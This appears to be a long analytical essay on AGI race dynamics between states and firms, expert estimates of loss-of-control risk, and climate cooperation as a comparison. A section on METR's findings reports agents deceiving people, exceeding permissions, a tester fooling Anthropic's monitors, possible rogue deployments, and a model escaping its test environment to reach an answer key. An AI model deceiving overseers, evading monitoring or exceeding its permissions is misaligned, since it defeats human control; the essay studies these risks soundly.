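Above V_P, a state would rather deploy first than come second. A state can't escape the catastrophe by letting its rival cause it, so the catastrophe gives it no reason to prefer second place. D therefore drops out of the comparison, which Tan calls the cancellation effect.

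A state with no rival would use a different test. It would deploy only if it expected to gain by doing so, which requires V to exceed a second threshold:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The threshold V_S rises with D. Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of alignment is 80% and the second mover gets nothing. Then V_P is 12.5 for any D, while V_S is 37.5 if D is 100 and 262.5 if D is 1,000.

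Tan calls the range between V_P and V_S the "suicide region", because a state in that range deploys even though it expects to lose by it. If AGI is worth 30 and D is 100, the first mover expects 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and the second mover expects −20, so a state deploys to avoid the larger loss from coming second. A larger catastrophe widens the region because it raises V_S and leaves V_P unchanged.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar region with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

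Tan's result holds even if the two states have different amounts to lose, because each state compares its own two roles and its own loss cancels out, whatever its size. But the result requires the two states' systems to be equally safe. A state that thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium".

The likelihood of catastrophe still affects V_P, because π remains in the formula. If the chance of alignment fell from 80% to 40%, V_P would double from 12.5 to 25, since a misaligned AGI wins its owner nothing. Tan therefore goes too far in writing that states deploy as if the risk were not there, because they still care how likely a catastrophe is, even though they ignore how bad it would be.

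A planner who counted both states' losses would wait much longer than either of them, until V reached 62.5 if D is 100 or 512.5 if D is 1,000. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D, paid only by the first mover, would raise V_P to the planner's threshold. A developer would post the money in advance and forfeit it by deploying without safety certification. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller penalty would still help. If the developers were states, no authority above them could collect it. Tan also suggests sharing the prize as a second remedy.

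### The contrast with a nuclear standoff

Tan uses the model to argue that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AI. In the nuclear version, a state decides whether to launch a first strike, π is the chance of destroying the rival's whole arsenal, and D is the loss if the strike fails to do so. A state that waits gets about zero, because the peace continues. Striking is then worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. This threshold rises with D and as the rival's weapons become harder to destroy. If D is 100, the threshold is 37.5 when a first strike has an 80% chance of success and 1,000 when the chance is 10%.

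The Lowy Institute article *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same argument without a formal model, calling mutually assured destruction "merely a baseline condition" in an AI race.

But the nuclear threshold is identical to V_S when the second mover gets nothing. The contrast comes entirely from what each version assumes a waiting state's rival will do. In the nuclear version the rival waits too, whereas in the AI version it deploys. Tan defends this difference by pointing out that nobody can retaliate against a state that has deployed an aligned AGI, which is a real difference from nuclear weapons. Still, inside the suicide region the rival also expects to lose by deploying, so it might hold back if it expected the other state to wait.

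### What changes if neither state deploys

Setting the two movers' payoffs equal leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. The table adds this possibility to the example in which AGI is worth 30. If both states try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first, and only the first incurs the deployment cost.

| Outcome | Payoff to this state if D = 100 | Payoff to this state if D = 1,000 |
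|---|---|---|
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
| This state deploys, the rival waits | −6 | −186 |
| Both try to deploy | −13 | −193 |
| This state waits, the rival deploys | −20 | −200 |

In both columns, a state does best to wait if its rival waits and to deploy if its rival deploys. This is an assurance game, so two states in the suicide region could both wait if they trusted each other.

The larger the catastrophe, the less trust the states need. If D is 100, a state should wait only if it is at least 54% sure that its rival will wait too, but if D is 1,000, it needs to be only about 4% sure. Tan's cancellation still holds, since going first beats coming second by 14 at both values of D. But the advantage of waiting together over deploying alone rises from 6 to 186.

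*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* draws a parallel with the atomic bomb. Scientists building the bomb worried at one point that detonating it could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, but they calculated before the first test that the probability was small. If the probability had been high enough, the post argues, an agreement not to build the bomb would have been an assurance game. A bomb that destroyed its builder would have been useless even to a state that was sure of getting it first.

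Tan anticipates the objection and discusses the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which a large enough shared loss makes mutual restraint stable. Tan argues that the model describes two states choosing before a race begins, and that states already racing should assume by default that a rival will accelerate. Here Tan assumes much of what needs to be proved. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept in *Against racing to AGI* that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race. But they consider such certainty implausible and point out that a state can influence whether its opponent races.

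As evidence for the model, Tan notes that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 just as researchers were warning of existential risk. But they would also have sped up if both governments had thought a catastrophe unlikely or had not thought about it.

Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to adopt penalties or share the prize, because it would only raise their estimate of D. But the table suggests that raising that estimate from 100 to 1,000 would make mutual waiting possible between states that barely trusted each other. A disaster might also persuade governments that alignment was less likely than they had thought, which would raise V_P even in Tan's model.

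### Whether restraint unravels

Restraint in the suicide region may not last if AGI keeps growing more valuable, because deployment will eventually become worthwhile in itself. The table does not show this. With D at 100, it happens when V reaches 37.5. The first mover then breaks even and the second mover loses 20, so neither state wants to be second.

A state that expects this day does better to deploy slightly earlier, at a small loss. Its rival can then plan to deploy earlier still. The first mover loses 6 when V is 30 and 14 when V is 20, and either is better than losing 20. The incentive to go first ends only when V is down to V_P, 12.5, where the first mover also loses 20. The prospect of a profitable AGI later could therefore destroy the restraint that both states prefer now.

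*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studied the same pressure between two firms adopting an ordinary technology. It found that the threat of preemption leaves the first and second adopter with equal profits. But if the gain from being first is small enough, both firms can adopt late.

In Tan's model, when V reaches V_S, the gain from being first equals the whole expected loss from the catastrophe, which is 20 if D is 100 and 200 if D is 1,000. A larger catastrophe therefore makes coming second worse at the point when deployment becomes worthwhile, but it also delays that point. If V grew by 10% a year from 30, it would reach V_S in a little over two years if D is 100 (V_S = 37.5) and in about 23 years if D is 1,000 (V_S = 262.5).

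The unravelling also depends on surprise. If deployment takes months of preparation that the rival can see and match, a state that starts early gains no lead and only sets off a contest that each side is equally likely to win. That contest is worth −13 when V is 30 and −10 when V is 37.5. Neither state gains by starting before V reaches 62.5 (or 512.5 if D is 1,000), the threshold at which Tan's planner would also deploy. The same payoffs therefore produce a reckless race if a state can act by surprise and a cautious one if its rival can respond in time.

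Waiting may also be more valuable than Tan allows. Tan argues that its value is effectively zero but leaves the calculation to future research. Under Tan's assumptions, safety improves with research time. If one period of research produces an 80% chance of alignment, a second period of the same length would raise it to 96%. Two states that waited together would cut the risk of misalignment from 20% to 4%, and neither would fall behind.

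### Firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms and no single moment of deployment. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the higher capability is the frontier. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed speed g, below 1. The firms are pacing when they move along the threshold together at speed g.

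Disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard rate, which may rise as the frontier gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β.

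The first cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race together with two that pace together. Profits grow at rate α − β if both race, but only at g(α − β) if both pace. Racing is the better of the two only if the hazard is smaller than the difference:

(1 − g)(α − β)

The second cutoff concerns a firm on the safety threshold whose rival is slightly behind and will race whatever happens. By slowing from 1 to g for a while, the leading firm gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. In return it avoids the hazard for that time, because its own capability sets the frontier. This is worth doing if the hazard is greater than:

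(1 − g)α

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, the cutoffs for the hazard are 0.5 and 1.0. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1.0, either can be an equilibrium. Both firms prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down, because the result depends on how its rival responds. Above 1.0, pacing is an equilibrium, but always racing no longer is. A constant hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster per unit of time, and a hazard of 1.0 means a 63% chance. The unit could be a year or a decade, so these figures are not predictions about real AI companies.

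When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value.

In this model, restraint is also easier to begin before the frontier has moved far beyond what safety research can handle. A pause does not make existing systems safe, so firms that have gone past the threshold remain in danger until safety research catches up. If they are too far past it, they prefer to keep racing, because by waiting they would lose growth without removing the danger soon enough. With a constant hazard of 0.8 and a discount rate of 3, the rate that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, two equally capable firms would give up on waiting once they were about 0.05 units of capability above the threshold, which they would reach after racing for a tenth of a time unit.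 Those firms are very impatient. More patient firms would wait longer, but they would also have a limit.

### When a rival's progress does more harm

The parameter β measures how much a rival's progress hurts a firm, so it resembles a state's concern about relative gains. The table shows how the cutoffs change with β and the other parameters when the hazard is constant.

| Case | α | β | g | Pacing possible from | Racing possible up to |
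|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A rival's progress does more harm | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Own progress brings more gain, a rival's does more harm | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety research is faster | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Raising β from 1 to 1.5 halves the hazard needed to sustain pacing. When both firms race, each one's progress then cancels more of the other's gain, so they gain less from racing together. The earlier finding that concern for relative gains can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma seems to conflict with this, but that calculation assumed that a state counts its rival's losses as its own gains. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses from its rival's progress but gains nothing directly from holding the rival back.

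The third row may be closer to the position of two great powers. A lead that lets one state coerce the other benefits the first and harms the second, so α and β would probably rise together. Pacing would still become possible at the same hazard, but racing would remain possible up to a hazard of 1.5 instead of 1.0. Such intense rivalry would still allow restraint, but it would make mutual racing harder to escape.

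Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states instead of firms in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and also find that the degree of rivalry matters. When the rivalry is moderate, or the trailing state has limited capabilities, that state holds off on deploying a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### Hidden progress

So far, each firm has been able to see its rival's speed immediately, which means the threat of a future race can deter both from racing now. Each can pace for as long as the other does and race forever if the other speeds up. That threat would be empty in Tan's game because the race ends once somebody deploys.

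But AI companies may use models internally before the public sees them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot observe the model. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival finds out. Both then race at full speed, so the lead never closes.

With the starting values in the table, firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag if a constant hazard is below 0.5, and can sustain it at any lag if the hazard is above 1.0. Between those values, they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag. For a hazard of 0.8 and a discount rate of 3, that maximum is about 0.35, roughly a third of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. If β were 1.5, the maximum would rise to about 0.45, because the race that follows discovery would hurt the cheating firm more. Joint racing remains a possible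 outcome at any lag, so better information can allow firms to pace but does not guarantee that they will.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. For example, the firms could let an outside organization such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) place an evaluator inside each company.

Their model may understate the danger of secrecy, because they treat a hidden system as posing no risk until the firm deploys it. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 caused harm while the company was still testing it. A government that learns about its rival's systems only when they are released could be exposed to danger before it has a chance to respond.

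Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that an irreversible choice does not by itself produce Tan's result. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never restart. The firm keeps its existing profits, though its rival's further progress erodes them, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends between two limits. The leading firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that kept wrongly assuming its rival was about to stop. A higher hazard lowers both limits. In one example, doubling the initial hazard from 0.2 to 0.4 halves the upper limit, from about 3.5 units of technology to 1.7.

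These limits can disappear when firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops must watch its rival pull ahead, and the danger grow, until the rival notices. If this takes too long, neither firm has a reason to stop first, so racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. Faster detection ensures that the race ends, but each firm still prefers to stop second, so both may go past the upper limit while they wait for confirmation.

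### Which model is closer to AI

The two models disagree partly because Tan varies the loss from a catastrophe while keeping its probability fixed, and Fudenberg and Koh vary the hazard while keeping the loss fixed at all future profits. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the size of the loss does matter in Tan's example once a rival can see preparations and match them. Likewise, a higher hazard restrains Fudenberg and Koh's firms less reliably if each learns too late what the other has done.

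AI development so far looks more like a choice of speed than a single irreversible move, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies have released many generations of models, and rivals can test each one and adjust their plans. No release has ended the competition. A government that slowed its companies for six months could speed them up again if its rival did not slow down too.

However, they model profit-maximizing firms, and suggest only in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A firm that falls behind in their model earns less but stays in business and can keep developing, whereas a state that fell behind a rival with a decisive advantage might lose its independence and its chance to respond. A state would therefore have good reason to fear even a small lead by a rival if it discovered that lead late.

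The last stage of a race could therefore fit Tan's model much better than the earlier stages do. Tan similarly expects that if inspections showed neither side was close to AGI, both could put safety first. But a state that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan calls this "breakout" instability and proposes sharing the prize to reduce it.

Whether shared danger restrains the two states then depends on how quickly a hidden lead could become decisive. Forethought's calculation suggested that a burst of AI progress that would once have taken a year might take two weeks as computing power grows. If inspectors reported every month, a state could respond to a year-long burst, but a two-week burst might be over before the next report arrived.

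## Disagreement over how likely loss of control is

The models discussed so far assume that both sides know the probability of catastrophe, but governments have to guess it. Informed people's guesses differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Cold War leaders had firmer evidence about the danger they faced. People had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and scientists had measured blast, heat and fallout in hundreds of tests. In 1979 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large Soviet attack would kill between 70 and 160 million Americans. The estimate left out nuclear winter, the cooling from smoke that scientists did not describe until 1983. Nobody knew how likely a nuclear war was, either, but a leader deciding whether to launch mainly needed to know what would follow, and even 70 million deaths would have been ruinous.

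A leader deciding whether to race on AI needs to know how likely the race is to end in catastrophe. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so the odds can't be estimated from past cases. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine them. AI researchers call their personal guesses p(doom), but some mean human extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99% or more.

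### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

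Each respondent also answered one of three questions about the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% for the question about AI advances in general and 10%, in a different random group, for the question about humans' inability to control AI. Inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than that for AI advances in general. The answers are rough impressions, and a change in wording can double the median.

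Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that focusing on speculative scenarios distracts from harms AI already does. Others suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part in the survey. Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 15% of the researchers contacted took part, a normal rate for such a survey. The median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also means that many estimates come from people who had hardly considered the question.

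Forecasting tournaments have produced lower figures. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that paired 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, with 11 worried experts to find out why such groups disagree. After discussing the question at length, neither group had moved much towards the other.

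The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of experts. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked them about the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

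Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks, including misaligned AI.

| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
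| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics in the collaboration (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried experts in the collaboration | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
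| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| Delphi experts, 2025, with no new safeguards (Saeri and colleagues) | Misaligned AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | About 17% |
| Delphi experts, 2025, with practical safeguards | Misaligned AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 9% |

The Delphi figure of 17% is not comparable to the one-in-six threshold in the earlier payoff example, though the numbers are close, because Saeri and colleagues count a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. Few governments would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a loss of that size. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

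### Why the estimates differ so much

An estimate of the chance of catastrophe combines at least three judgments: how likely very capable AI is to arrive within the period considered, how likely humans are to lose control of it, and how likely that loss is to ruin everyone. Because these probabilities are multiplied, moderate differences on each can produce a very large difference in the total. The figures below are made up to match the totals in the collaboration.

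| Judgment | Sceptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives by 2100 | 40% | 80% |
| If it arrives, humans lose control of it | 10% | 50% |
| If they lose control, the result is ruin | 3% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 0.12% | 20% |

The speed of progress cannot explain the whole gap. In the 2026 survey, the median expert's risk estimate was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, while the two groups' estimates in the collaboration differed by a factor of more than 150. The two groups disagreed partly about timing. When asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried experts a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

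Past forecasting accuracy does not show whose estimate of the risk to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts from 2022 against 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a much more worried group, three-quarters of whom gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of over 10%. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. But someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about whether humans can control a superintelligence.

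### The case that catastrophe is unlikely

Many sceptics of loss of control still expect AI to be very important. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes a "normal technology" view, which compares AI to electricity. Electric motors transformed industry only after firms had rebuilt their factories around them. If AI spreads through companies, armies and public agencies in the same way, people will have years to notice failures and correct them.

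Sceptics also doubt that an uncontrolled system could do so much damage. It would have to defeat people who could cut its power, isolate networks and use other AI systems against it. Models that solve a hard problem once may fail at a similar one the next time, and a secret attempt to take power leaves little room for mistakes. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules long before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

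It is also uncertain whether advanced AI systems would have a motive to seek power. The claim that almost any ambitious goal would give them one comes mainly from theory. The 2023 survey asked researchers how likely it was that some AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. Taking action to gain power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

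Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers about what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer, at about 11%, was deliberate misuse by criminals and others. The survey is good evidence of researchers' priorities but weak evidence of how likely they think these risks are, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

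### The case that it is likely

People who fear catastrophe reject the comparison with electricity because an AI system pursuing the wrong goal, unlike an electric motor, might work out how to avoid being switched off. The Federation of American Scientists calls this the "autonomous power" view, because it treats AI systems as possible actors in their own right.

On this view, sceptics may not have the time they are counting on. If AI systems do most AI research, capabilities could advance faster than institutions can respond. Experts have already revised their expectations upwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to reach a "time horizon" of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take human experts that long. A preview of Anthropic's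 Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

Small disasters may not give the warning that sceptics expect, because a capable system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. The risk also accumulates over time. A 1% chance each year of permanently losing control adds up to about 18% over 20 years, above the one-in-six threshold. Someone who thinks each year will probably be safe can therefore still consider the overall danger too high.

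### What METR found inside AI companies

METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, looked for direct evidence about the risk of loss of control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

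METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

Both sides can find support in the details. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The later incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face fits this pattern, since the model was trying to get an answer key and there is no sign that it was seeking lasting control over anything.

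METR also tested the safeguards by having one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Reading a model's written reasoning was a strong safeguard because models at the time needed to write out their reasoning for hard tasks. The safeguard would weaken if later models could do those tasks without it.

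The companies could withdraw from the exercise without an announcement and could remove private information from the published report. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. The findings still make it hard to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but they are much less informative about the chance that a future superintelligence would ruin everyone. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

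Such findings may not settle the dispute. The participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to one of these leading questions to narrow their gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one.

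### How the two governments describe the danger

The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Its discussion of security risks focused on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and recommended research on understanding and controlling AI. But it presented this unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other areas where lives are at stake, not as a danger to humanity.

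China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published that September, is more explicit. The Chinese cybersecurity standards committee and computer emergency centre that drafted it warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. However, the framework is guidance, not law, and only weeks earlier China's cabinet had launched its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI rapidly through the economy.

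The American government took a more active interest in the dangers of advanced models in 2026. In June it issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. An export control suggests concern about who uses a model more than about whether anyone can control it. By September, though, Bessent was including runaway agents among the main dangers he wanted to discuss with China. Xi raised much the same danger in November when he called for AI to be kept under human control.

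This agreement on wording does not show how likely either government thinks a catastrophe is, since neither the Action Plan nor Framework 2.0 gives a probability. A government that put the risk at 1% and one that put it at 30% could both sign a statement in favour of human control.

### The lower estimate decides

In the payoff example, suppose one government puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and its rival puts it at 10%, and each thinks the risk is the same whether one state races or both do. At 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so the rival races.

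One government's low estimate of the risk is enough to start the race, even if the other government is worried. The worried government would hold back if its rival did, but it can see that its rival won't, so it races too. If it thought that joining in would raise the risk to 35%, it would hold back and leave its rival to race alone.

An agreement may still be possible. The less worried government, which puts the risk at 10%, also prefers mutual restraint (worth 0) to a mutual race (worth −41). It would break an informal understanding, because racing alone is worth 40, but it would keep to an agreement that penalized cheating by more than 40. It would prefer a mutual race only if it put the risk below about 2%.

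The researchers' 5% and the AI experts' 3% fall between 2% and one in six, where restraint needs enforcement. The superforecasters' 0.38% falls below 2%, where this government would have no interest in an agreement. These comparisons are rough because the survey answers also cover futures in which nobody races. The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. At 0.38%, a government should still decline to race against a restrained rival if it thinks catastrophe is more than about 262 times as bad as winning is good, which is not an absurd ratio for human extinction.

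Honest mistakes also make racing more likely. Suppose the true risk is 20%, and each government independently has an equal chance of estimating it at 10%, 20% or 30%. A single government has a one-in-three chance of estimating 10%, which is below the threshold for racing. With two governments, the chance that at least one estimates 10% is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%, and with three it is about 70%. When any party can act alone, the most optimistic one tends to decide for everyone, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

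### Why a rival may not believe a warning

If the worried government warns that the danger is greater than its rival thinks, the rival has reason to doubt the warning, because any government would like its competitor to slow down. In the payoff example, a government that privately put the risk at 5% would get 70 if it raced while its rival held back, and −15.5 if both raced. It would therefore have nearly as much reason to warn its rival as a government that was truly afraid.

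Warnings of nuclear winter raised the same suspicion during the Cold War. American scientists did much of the early research, but American intelligence analysts concluded in the mid-1980s that the Soviet Union was exploiting the theory for propaganda. Even a scientifically serious warning is easy for a rival to dismiss when it is also politically useful.

American and Chinese officials have similar grounds for suspicion about AI. When researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in 2023, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, objected that it would simply benefit China. Chinese officials describe American chip controls as an attempt to hold back China's development, and may see American warnings about superintelligence the same way. The state that is behind has an especially obvious motive to exaggerate the risk, since a pause would give it time to catch up.

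A government's warning is more believable if the government also accepts a disadvantage, for example by slowing its own laboratories first. It could also share evidence that the rival's scientists can check. Beijing would be more likely to believe METR's findings if Chinese researchers could repeat the tests on the same internal models, but that would require the American companies to show a rival their most capable systems.

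## Climate change as a test case

Governments have disagreed much less about the danger of climate change than about the danger of AI, so climate negotiations offer some evidence of what a shared belief in a danger can achieve. Under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which took effect in 1994, more than 180 countries accepted the goal of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* notes that the convention only urged countries to limit their emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 22 billion tonnes in 1992 to more than 37 billion in 2024.

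A country that cuts its emissions pays the cost itself, while every other country shares the benefit. It may also lose factories and jobs to countries that cut nothing.

### From Byrd-Hagel to the carbon border charge

The US Senate raised the concern about lost industry before negotiators had finished the first treaty with binding emissions limits. In July 1997 it voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period.

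The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators completed that December, did not meet the Senate's terms. It committed industrialized countries to cut their combined emissions to 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012 but set no limits for China or India. Even the binding targets were partly voluntary. According to *Politicization Conflicts in Global Climate Governance*, developed countries wrote down their own targets in the final hours and handed them to the secretariat without further negotiation.

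In a 1998 article on the Kyoto Protocol, the economist Scott Barrett noted that President Bill Clinton would not send the treaty to the Senate until key developing countries participated meaningfully. President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001, citing the exemption of China and India and the cost to the American economy. The treaty could take effect only if countries with 55% of the industrialized world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. The United States accounted for 36%, so without it nearly all the others had to join. Kyoto took effect in 2005, after Russia ratified it.

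The worry about competitiveness had some basis. *Kyoto and Trade* examined American imports in more than 200 industries between 1990 and 2010. Once Kyoto was in force, countries with targets exported less to the United States in high-emission industries than countries without targets. The relationship was about as strong as that between exports and a country's supply of capital and labour. Some of these countries may have specialized in cleaner goods before Kyoto, so the comparison does not prove that the treaty moved production abroad. If production does move, the country that cuts its emissions loses business and the climate gains little.

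The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target, which should have made it easier to accept. President Donald Trump nevertheless announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, describing the agreement as "other countries gaining a financial advantage over the United States". The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, President Joe Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

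That same month Trump also ordered the United States to leave the UN climate convention, which no country had done before. A withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States will remain a party until at least January 2027. The dispute is now about whether the danger is real as well as who should pay. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was a "con job". A government's belief in a shared danger can therefore disappear after an election, and an AI agreement that relied on such a belief would face the same risk.

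The European Union has kept its emissions limits and tried to protect its industry from competitors without them. Since January 2026, its carbon border charge has applied to imports of goods such as steel, cement and aluminium. Suppose a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions and European producers pay €75 for each tonne emitted. The full charge would be €150, minus any carbon price the foreign producer had already paid at home. Under the rules adopted in 2023, importers pay 2.5% of this in the first year, or €3.75, and the full amount from 2034. The charge lets Europe limit its emissions with less harm to its competitiveness, and it gives exporting countries a reason to price carbon themselves.

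### Relative gains in climate, ozone and trade

Trump's complaint about Paris concerned relative gains. In *Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains*, Grundig (2006) tested whether such concerns could explain why states cooperate more on some problems than others. Grundig built one model for goods that states can withhold from others, such as trade, and another for goods they cannot, such as a stable climate or an intact ozone layer. The models predicted more cooperation on trade and ozone than on climate, and Grundig found that pattern in practice.

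Grieco's formula helps to show why a good that nobody can withhold is difficult. Suppose a state pays a cost c for a measure that brings it and its rival a benefit b each. The state gains b − c and the rival gains b, so the rival comes out ahead by c. The state's utility is:

U = (b − c) − kc

The state acts only if b is greater than (1 + k)c, so concern for relative gains raises the benefit it needs before it will do something that helps everyone. Trade is easier because a state that refuses a deal gets none of the benefit and falls behind those who accept.

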